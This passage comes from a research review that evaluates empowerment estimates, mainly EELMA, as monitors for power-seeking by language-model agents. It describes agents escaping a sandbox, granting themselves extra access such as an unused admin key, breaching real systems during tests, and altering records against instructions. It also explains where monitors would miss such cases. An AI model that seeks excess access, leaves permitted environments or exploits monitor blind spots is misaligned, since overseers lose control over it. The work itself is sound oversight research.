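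The floor also doesn't measure satisfaction. If a system satisfied eight of the ten goals in every session regardless of what users did, 80% of users would get what they wanted, but the floor would be zero because their wishes would make no difference to the outcome. This makes the floor useful to someone concerned about people gradually losing control to helpful machines.

The monitor is difficult to use in practice because it needs labels for what each user was trying to do, and it doesn't count goals that aren't on the list. A system could keep its floor high by persuading its users to want only easy things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the floor as a training reward, because the system would then corrupt the measurement.

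### Losses compared with gains

Tracking how much empowerment people lose detects harm better than tracking the agent's own empowerment. It avoids false alarms from the basement lights, the balanced pole and the agent's notebook, which all raise an agent's own score without affecting anyone. It also detects harms that the agent's own score can miss, such as an assistant keeping a bystander frozen.

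Measuring the power that others lose has two serious weaknesses as a way to detect power-seeking. First, losses have many causes, and the assistants that disempowered bystanders were only pursuing a user's interests. Second, the losses can come too late. An agent that has copied every password in an office, or taken control of the locks without using them, has caused no loss yet. Measures based on the agent's current behaviour, including individual power and the satisfaction floor, would stay the same until it acted.

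The last column of the table of locks would give an earlier warning, because it falls as soon as the agent gets the panel. Li and Dennis's score works on the same principle but considers only a single hostile move. Harris and simonsdsuo's version of POWER is less pessimistic because it averages over goals the AI might have. The human's POWER is already low when the AI is merely close enough to block the corridor. Either measure could help a monitor identify which of an agent's gains give it power over others.

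Many of the remaining gains would still be legitimate. A building's security system has to control the locks, and if it turned hostile, people could lose as much as they would to an agent that took over the lock panel without permission. To distinguish the two, the monitor still needs information about the agent's task, such as whether it was to guard the doors or to adjust the lights.

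## Measurements on language-model agents: does empowerment track capability?

A language-model agent's logs record what it saw and did, so a monitor can work from them. Song and colleagues built EELMA to estimate empowerment from such logs. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the original project plan from the winter 2024–25 round of the MATS research training programme, presents EELMA as a way to detect power-seeking without a list of warning signs. The EELMA paper, first posted in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is mainly about whether agents with more empowerment do better at their tasks.

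The answer also matters for detection. If the score closely tracks competence, any capable agent will score high, whatever its motives. If the link is loose, something else also affects the score, and people using it to monitor agents need to know whether that factor is power.

### From a log to a score

EELMA turns each log into triples of a state, the action the agent took there, and a later state from the same run. The number of steps to the later state is random and geometrically distributed. A pretrained encoder turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, which a small trainable network shortens to 32 numbers. EELMA represents a state and an action together by adding their two lists.

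More small networks then produce the two contrastive scores described earlier, the first with the action and the second without it. The estimate is the average difference between them.

Suppose an agent on a shop's front page clicks "My orders" and is reading an old receipt five steps later. By the first score, the receipt is eight times as likely as it is among futures in general, and by the second, it is twice as likely. This step then contributes log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits. Most steps contribute far less, because many clicks change little and later actions soon outweigh earlier ones, so the averages in the experiments are all below 1 bit.

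Training takes about four hours on one graphics processor, so the cost would not deter a developer from monitoring an agent this way.

### Agreement with direct counts

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text games small enough for direct counting. In Gridworld, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random square of a five-by-five grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks, which have 81 possible configurations. Across the states of each game, EELMA's estimates and the direct counts had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

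The estimates also made sense. Empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes shut the agent into two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could push the boxes. In Hanoi, it was higher with the disks spread over several rods than with all of them on one. Legal moves scored well above illegal ones, which change nothing.

The games suit the method in a way that a real deployment might not, because each run has a random goal. The direct counts group runs by the position of the pieces, whatever the goal, so even a perfect player makes different moves from the same position. The score depends on this variation. An agent that did the same job every day would vary its actions much less, and their low entropy would limit its score.

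### Reasoning, memory and model size

Song and colleagues then varied the agent in the same games. Removing the prompt's instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the estimate in Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models had higher estimated empowerment than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference within the Gemma and Llama families. Across all these variations, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward.

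The options in the game were the same throughout, so potential empowerment did not change. Only the agent's use of those options changed, which supports reading the score as a measure of competence. An agent with a great deal of access can therefore score close to zero if it is bad at using that access.

The drop to 0.01 bits could be because the agent, without reasoning, attempts impossible moves or because it makes the same move every time it returns to a square. Repetition would lower the score even if each move had a large effect.

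Song and colleagues made the puzzles harder by putting four to seven boxes in a smaller grid and using three to five disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the number of boxes or disks rose, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum possible, as computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and their rewards fell too. Someone who monitored only effective empowerment could conclude that an agent had become less powerful when its environment had only become harder to use.

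### The same position in different words

Direct counting fails when the same state appears under many descriptions. To test whether EELMA works better in this case, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword every observation, with instructions to be "maximally creative". One rewording described the disks on a rod as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

The table combines two sets of results from the paper. The errors are root-mean-square differences from direct counts on the original text, and the averages come from an appendix.

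| Method | Gridworld error (bits) | Hanoi error (bits) | Gridworld average (bits) | Hanoi average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count, original text | – | – | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Direct count, reworded text | 0.302 | 0.438 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, original text | 0.056 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.048 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, rewording the text hardly changed EELMA's estimates but reduced the direct count almost to zero. The Hanoi results conflict. EELMA's errors were slightly smaller on reworded text than on the original, but its average estimate on reworded text was more than 90% below the true value.

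The two results can't both describe the same estimates averaged in the same way. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the difference between the averages, and that difference is 0.295 − 0.025 = 0.27 bits, more than twice the stated error of 0.127. The results may come from different training runs or from different weightings of the 81 configurations. The main text describes the method as robust, but according to the appendix it only partly handles the rewording and does worse in Hanoi. The appendix is the safer guide for a monitor, because it describes how the estimate of an agent's influence could fall almost to zero when only the wording had changed.

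The choice of encoder also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues compared three encoders on the reworded Gridworld and found errors from 0.034 to 0.054 bits, with the smallest encoder, MiniLM, the most accurate. Leaving another encoder unchanged gave an error of 0.107 bits, close to the average of the quantity being measured. Training a small set of added weights halved that error, but retraining the whole encoder, or just its last two layers, made training collapse. Song and colleagues used direct counts to identify the best choice. No such counts exist for real websites, where the paper uses a much larger encoder that was not part of this comparison.

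### Asking a language model to guess

A simpler approach is to describe the agent's behaviour to a language model and ask it how empowered the agent is. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics on the agent's moves. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's were within 28% of the direct counts.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the language model's estimates than it looks. The model was told to give a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits, and was shown 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good answers. A model that answered 3 every time would have overestimated the Gridworld average in the table above by a factor of 22 and the Hanoi average by a factor of 10. The prompt also defined potential empowerment, whereas the direct counts measure effective empowerment. A fairer test would check whether the model ranked the states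 correctly, which it could do even if it overestimated their empowerment by a roughly constant factor.

### Results on simulated websites

WebArena is a benchmark that asks agents to carry out everyday tasks on websites modelled on real ones, such as finding the price range of a printer in an online shop. Song and colleagues ran four models on four of its sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a copy of Reddit, and GitLab, where programmers share code. They added goals written by language models to get more varied logs for EELMA, but measured performance only on the original tasks.

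They measure performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. The table shows the three models for which they publish detailed results.

| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 180 | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 26 of 180 | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| GitLab | o3 | 22 of 181 | 0.035 | 0.38 |
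| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 17 of 182 | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 27 of 182 | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 31 of 182 | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 29 of 187 | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 24 of 187 | 0.066 | 0.69 |
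| Shopping | o3 | 28 of 187 | 0.059 | 0.55 |

The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin. Computing ordinary linear correlations from the averages in the table gives the same range, but each correlation is based on only three models. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation of at least 0.83 about 19% of the time, and at least 0.94 about 11% of the time. Agreement across three sites is stronger evidence than a result from one, but all three correlations use the same models, and much of the agreement is due to GPT-4o having both the highest empowerment and the highest reward on each site.

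Empowerment tracked reward less well for the other two models. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower empowerment. The mismatch is clearer on Reddit, where o3 completed more than three times as many tasks.

The correlation between empowerment and performance also depends on using a performance measure that rewards speed. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15, a difference that could easily be chance, yet o3's empowerment was 0.39 bits and GPT-4o's was 0.71. Successful runs took o3 about 20 steps on average and GPT-4o about 14. If we replace discounted reward with the plain success rate, the correlation is still 0.84 on GitLab but drops to 0.29 on Shopping Admin and 0.19 on Reddit. An agent that checks its work or takes a roundabout route may spread the same influence over more steps, and so have lower empowerment at each step.

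No measure tracked performance on the Shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that its tasks need numerical reasoning, so agents are not limited by their control over the site. A simpler explanation is that all three models performed about equally well, which left little variation for any score to predict. But their empowerment ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 bits, so models can differ considerably in empowerment without a corresponding difference in ability.

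### Comparing scores between sites

When Song and colleagues pooled all four models and sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39 over 16 points. If the points were independent and empowerment were unrelated to reward, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in seven. Empowerment correlated with reward more strongly than five simpler measures from the same logs, including the variety of pages an agent visited (0.16) and the variety of its actions (0.09).

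The correlation is low mostly because it combines sites that have different typical scores. For example, GPT-4o-mini had higher estimated empowerment on the Shopping site than GPT-4o had on the administration pages, although GPT-4o completed a similar share of its tasks and earned about the same reward. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, has a known problem on Reddit, but the 12 rows in the table exclude this model and still give a rank correlation of only 0.43.

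More worryingly for monitoring power, all three models scored lowest on the shop administration pages. Each model scored higher as a customer, who has less power over a shop than its administrator does. The sites have different page layouts and tasks, so scores may not be comparable between them. If they aren't, a monitor needs a separate threshold for each site and can't use the score to tell which site gives an agent the most control.

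### High scores without more power

Qwen2.5-32B's Reddit score was too high because the agent left the sandboxed copy of the site in 43 of its 106 runs (about 40%). Most of these visits were to the real Reddit, and others were to blank pages or Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" but attribute it to the agent confusing the copy with the original. Pages outside the sandbox look different from those inside it, so the action that led to them is easier to identify, which raises the estimate.

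For a measure of capability, this is an error. A security team might still find the visit useful to know about, because an agent that leaves its permitted environment deserves attention even if it left by accident. But the estimate gives no reason to treat the visit as a breach, since reaching a blank page can raise the score just as reaching a sensitive one can. A list of permitted addresses would catch every such visit without estimating anything.

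The second failure comes from τ-bench, in which an agent uses a company's software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on its airline and retail tasks. In the retail tasks, weak models scored high on empowerment because they made many different invalid tool calls. An illegal move in Gridworld changes nothing and scores low, but different invalid tool calls can return different error messages, such as one for a misspelled name and another for a missing order number. The agent's choice of mistake then determines what it reads next, which counts as influence even though no order has changed.

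This is a more ordinary form of the notebook problem from the reinforcement-learning work. A better estimator would not solve it, because the state does contain the information. A monitor would have to leave error messages out of the state, or record changes to the company's database instead of the text on the agent's screen.

The τ-bench results are also weak evidence about capability. The rank correlation with reward was 0.71, but it was based on only six points, and Song and colleagues call it descriptive. The rewards are doubtful too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where some tasks are deliberately impossible and doing nothing counts as correct. The Qwen agents passed 3% to 7% of the retail tasks and 28%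 to 34% of the airline tasks, so they did no better, or barely better, than an agent that does nothing.

The evidence suggests that the empowerment score is a promising indicator of performance when agents work on the same site and their performance really differs. This is a weaker claim than the one in a summary for general readers on the conference's website, which states that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in web browsing and customer service.

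### Newer agents

The agents in these tests are weak by current standards. They completed between 5% and 17% of the tasks on each WebArena site in the table, while a leaderboard maintained by the company Steel lists a system with a 74.3% success rate on WebArena. Agents have also improved quickly on τ-bench. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o3 completed 20% of the airline tasks and that Claude Opus 4.1, released four months later, completed 54%.

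No one appears to have repeated Song and colleagues' tests on newer models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses empowerment to train a coding assistant, and Garg and colleagues adapt EELMA for simulated robots. Neither checks whether estimated empowerment tracks the capability of current language-model agents.

The correlation between empowerment and ability could weaken among strong agents, or even become negative. When most runs fail, a higher empowerment score can distinguish agents that make progress from agents that are stuck. Once most runs succeed, agents differ more in how consistently they choose the right action, and consistency lowers the score, as it did at the fork.

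Researchers could test this by running a series of models, from weak to strong, on the same tasks and seeing where the score stops rising. Until someone does, a falling score in a newer agent could mean either less influence or greater reliability.

### Capability and propensity

Even a perfect measure of an agent's capability would do little to predict how the agent tends to use it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general ability, so a linear relationship with ability accounts for only about 1% of the variation in safety between models. An empowerment estimate that worked only by tracking general ability would be unlikely to predict safety much better.

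*VirtualCrime* (2026) found a similar separation in simulated crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly equal at carrying out individual steps but differed widely in their tendency towards what the paper calls "over-harm". The paper concludes that evaluators should measure capability and propensity separately.

These comparisons are between whole models. A monitor could still learn something from changes within a single run by comparing them with what the task required. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) build that comparison into their test in *SysAdmin*. They put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them administration tasks that they could complete without any extra power. For each task, they defined the minimum resources and permissions an agent would need, and they counted an agent as power-seeking only if it went beyond that minimum.

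For example, an agent asked to set up secure remote logins might also add its own key to the administrator's account, giving itself a way back in that the task never called for. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. Language models judged each agent from its commands and written reasoning. They tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues used human labels to correct the results. Over 2,800 tasks, the corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to about 5% per model. In a separate test where the prompt told the agent to seek power, the judges caught every case, although such open power-seeking is presumably easier to spot than the spontaneous kind.

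The two approaches can also give different results for the extra key. The key increases what the agent could do later, so potential empowerment rises. But EELMA bases its estimate on the futures the agent actually produces. If the agent never uses the key, its later observations may look almost the same as without it, and the estimate would barely change. An agent that did its job well and took nothing extra could easily score higher than one with an unused key.

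## The login experiment: a direct test of detection

In another experiment by Song and colleagues, an agent has to log in to the administration panel of an online shop. Unlike the agent with the unused key, it uses its new access straight away. They present the experiment as a case study of power-seeking and test whether a successful login gets a higher state-action score than a failed attempt.

### The experiment and its results

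WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues switched this off for the shop's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them into a login form before it could do any of 182 ordinary tasks. Song and colleagues call that page hidden, but the system prompt in their appendix includes the page's address and a statement that it contains credentials. WebArena gives no reward for logging in.

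GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when its prompt included one earlier step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, even with the memory. The analysis of scores therefore covers only GPT-4o with memory.

The table shows the average score for each kind of entry. The last column gives the average of the per-run averages, so a run with many attempts counts no more than a run with one.

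| Entry | Number | Average by action (bits) | Average by run (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid entries | 702 | 0.365 | 0.268 |
| All invalid entries | 287 | −0.127 | −0.094 |
| Valid usernames | 458 | 0.448 | – |
| Invalid usernames | 22 | 0.170 | – |
| Valid passwords | 244 | 0.210 | 0.154 |
| Invalid passwords | 265 | −0.152 | −0.112 |

The difference between valid and invalid entries is statistically significant overall and for passwords (p < 0.001 for both), but not for usernames (p = 0.32). Song and colleagues point out that there were few invalid usernames, and that a correct username achieves nothing if the password is wrong.

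This is an encouraging result for EELMA, which learns without rewards or labels. No one marked which entries were valid or specified that logging in mattered.

### Comparing usernames with passwords

The overall gap of 0.49 bits by action is inflated because the valid and invalid groups contain different mixes of usernames and passwords. About two thirds of the valid entries are usernames, while 92% of the invalid ones are passwords, and usernames score higher than passwords whether or not they are valid. The gap is 0.28 bits among usernames alone and 0.36 bits among passwords alone.

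Valid usernames score more than twice as high as valid passwords, which is also odd, since the password finally opens the panel. This may be because an agent that types the right username has usually read the credentials page and is about to type the right password too. The username then predicts the login without causing it. If the state given to EELMA doesn't show whether the agent has read that page, EELMA will count this prediction as influence.

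Typing a valid password doesn't always give the agent new access either. The agent typed a valid password 244 times but logged in during only 137 runs, so at least 107 of those entries did not produce a run's first successful login.

### Scores below zero

The true state-action score is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A single future can have a negative score if it is less likely after the action than usual, but the average over all futures that follow the action is at least zero. The negative averages for invalid entries must therefore come from estimation errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and attribute the errors to limited samples and imperfect approximation. They argue that relative values are still useful where the estimator follows the true values.

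The errors are large compared with the effect. The average for invalid passwords is at least 0.15 bits too low. Raising it to zero, the lowest possible true value, would cut the password gap from 0.36 to 0.21 bits.

An error that was the same for every entry would not affect the gap. But EELMA's scores contain leftover terms that can differ from one action to another, so the error may be larger for invalid entries than for valid ones, or even go in the opposite direction. The shop has no direct counts to check this against.

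### Scores that depend on the agent's habits

As at the fork, an action scores lower the more often the agent takes it. A login that leads to completely different futures would score 1 bit if the agent logged in half the time, but only about 0.015 bits if it logged in 99% of the time.

In practice, an agent that types a wrong password can try again. Suppose the agent always reaches the panel after a valid password and reaches it half the time after an invalid one. If we ignore everything else the agent might do at the login form, the true scores are as follows.

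| Share of passwords that are valid | Score for a valid password (bits) | Score for an invalid password (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.83 |

In the experiment, 48% of the passwords were valid. At that rate, the model gives 0.43 bits for a valid password and 0.19 for an invalid one, so valid passwords should score higher, as they did. But once the agent gets the password right more than 60% of the time, invalid passwords score higher, because failure is then the unusual event.

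How often the agent recovers from a mistake affects the exact crossover but not the direction of the effect. The published result may therefore depend on GPT-4o being bad at logging in. Newer agents complete far more web tasks, so repeating the experiment with one of them would be an easy way to test this.

### Access that the task required

Song and colleagues describe the aim of the case study as detecting when an agent accesses "more resources than intended". But the experiment's designers intended the agent to log in, since it couldn't do its tasks otherwise and its prompt included directions to the credentials. A policy that completed the tasks with as little power as possible would also log in, so the agent gained no excess power. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that EELMA can detect when an agent gains access.

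Song and colleagues' own caveat, that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking, fits this result better than the case study's title does.

Comparing valid with invalid entries also separates attempts by success rather than intent. An agent that guesses ten wrong passwords may be trying just as hard to get in as one that guesses correctly, and a security team would want to know about both.

A better experiment would keep the login form and change the task. In one group of runs, the agent would need the panel. In a second, it would have the same credentials but could finish its work on the public pages. A third group could include a login that works but opens an account with no extra powers. If EELMA measures control, its scores should be lower in the third group. Its scores at the login form could not distinguish the first two groups unless the recorded state included the task.

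### From a difference in averages to a detector

Song and colleagues report no threshold, no false-alarm rate and no test on logins that weren't in EELMA's training data. A significant difference between two averages can't replace these. It can occur with a poor detector or an almost perfect one. Suppose the scores for both kinds of password are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 bits. With the number of passwords in the experiment, a gap of 0.36 bits between the averages would still be significant at p < 0.001, but a threshold halfway between them would catch only 56% of valid passwords and would flag 44% of invalid ones. If the standard deviation were 0.1 bits, the same gap would give an almost perfect detector.

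A monitor would also have to distinguish valid logins from an agent's other actions, not just from failed logins. In the main WebArena experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits per action on the shop's administration pages, where it was already logged in, compared with 0.365 bits for the average valid login entry. The two figures come from different logs, so they may not be directly comparable. In the example runs that Song and colleagues plot, the score rises sharply at the login. But they publish no comparison between logins and ordinary clicks across all the runs, so we can't tell whether logins would stand out.

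The logs contained 989 username and password entries, which gave the estimator many examples of the behaviour, but a real break-in might happen only once. Song and colleagues suggest that empowerment could detect such events without anyone listing them in advance, which would be an advantage over a simple record of successful logins. To test this, researchers could train the estimator on logs that leave out one kind of access, such as a login or a change of permissions, and then see how it scores the first example of that kind.

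### Labels from other evidence

To test whether high scores identify power-seeking, someone must label which runs involve it without looking at the scores. No published study appears to have compared empowerment estimates with such labels.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, explain how such labels can go wrong. They compare research on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those researchers reported impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

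Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions and rule out more mundane explanations. One such explanation is that the model is just following instructions, which is also the obvious explanation for the login.

They also criticise a study of cheating at chess that counted some merely unexpected moves as hacking. Such labels would be especially misleading here because EELMA's score is higher when an action's consequences are unusual. The score would therefore agree with labels based on unusual behaviour even if neither had anything to do with power.

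The labels in SysAdmin, the benchmark of Linux administration tasks, are more suitable because Azarm and colleagues compare what an agent did with what its task needed. They chose tasks in which extra power might look useful. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself administrator rights without a password. The agent records each command with its stated reasons, so the logs contain most of what an empowerment estimator needs.

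The main limitation is the small number of positive cases. If the 2,800 tasks were divided equally among the seven models, each model did 400. At the highest corrected rate of about 5%, that gives 20 cases for one model and fewer for the others. If a detector caught 18 of those 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Azarm and colleagues can produce more cases by telling a model to seek power, but because that model is following instructions, those cases can only test whether a detector recognises the behaviour, not whether it recognises a tendency that nobody asked for.

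### Labels that change during training

Another approach is to compare versions of a single model. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its later training. Each version responded to the same 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed an unrequested goal of this kind.

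The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, 38.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It then fell to 11.8% by the end of training. These figures are imprecise because there were only 76 scenarios. The 95% confidence intervals are 34–58% at the peak and 5–20% at the end. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after learning from example answers to 22.4% at the end of training.

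This pattern would be useful for testing empowerment because the model's general ability presumably improved throughout. A score that only tracked ability would keep rising while the labelled behaviour declined. But the models only wrote about what they would do, so there are no action logs from which to estimate empowerment. Someone would have to run the saved versions as agents and label their behaviour again.

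The labels also depend heavily on the judge. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. Agreement was 75.00% at the first stage, where GPT-4o flagged 25.00% of responses, and 88.16% at the end, where it flagged 11.84%. At each of these stages, the agreement and flag rates add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Gemini had flagged nothing. The average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at both stages, as it would if Gemini had scored every response as zero.

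Gemini flagged almost nothing at any stage, so agreement rose whenever GPT-4o flagged less. This is a simpler explanation for the high agreement at the end than the paper's suggestion that the final responses were easier to classify. Gemini's labels therefore don't support the rise and fall, and people would need to label a sample of the responses before anyone used them to test a detector.

### Incidents on real systems

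Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

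These incidents would be a hard test for an empowerment estimate. The exercises asked the models to break into a fictional target, but breaking into a real company's system could raise empowerment just as much. The models had permission only for the fictional target, and the formula for empowerment doesn't account for permission.

Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An empowerment estimate based only on actions and their results could have an advantage in such cases because it would not use the model's explanation of what it was doing.

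Not all unauthorised behaviour increases an agent's power. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Running the commands gives an agent new control over a system, but submitting a form may not increase its later options. A validation study should therefore label whether an action was permitted separately from whether it increased the agent's power. Otherwise, it will count a low empowerment estimate for submitting the form as a missed case of power-seeking.

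Anthropic has also published case studies of models that acted against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or coaching a person to act on the model's behalf, and offers them as reference points for measuring similar failures. The coaching case would test a known weakness of empowerment, which Song and colleagues say doesn't capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

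### When the bad cases are rare

The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 10 of every 1,000 episodes involve unsanctioned power-seeking, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

| Bad episodes per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
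| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The top row corresponds to the highest rate of power-seeking in SysAdmin. With 10 bad episodes per 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% before half of the flags were correct. Confirming a rate this low requires testing the detector on many harmless episodes. If it raises no false alarms in 300 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

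Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how rare serious cases can be. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. An empowerment screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 24 million of the same transcripts.

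A second check can help a great deal if its errors differ from the first one's. In the example with 10 bad episodes per 1,000, suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Of the 59 flagged episodes, it would also flag about eight of the nine bad ones and only two or three of the harmless ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. A second empowerment estimate from the same logs would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. Comparing the agent's new access with what its task required is more likely to catch those errors.
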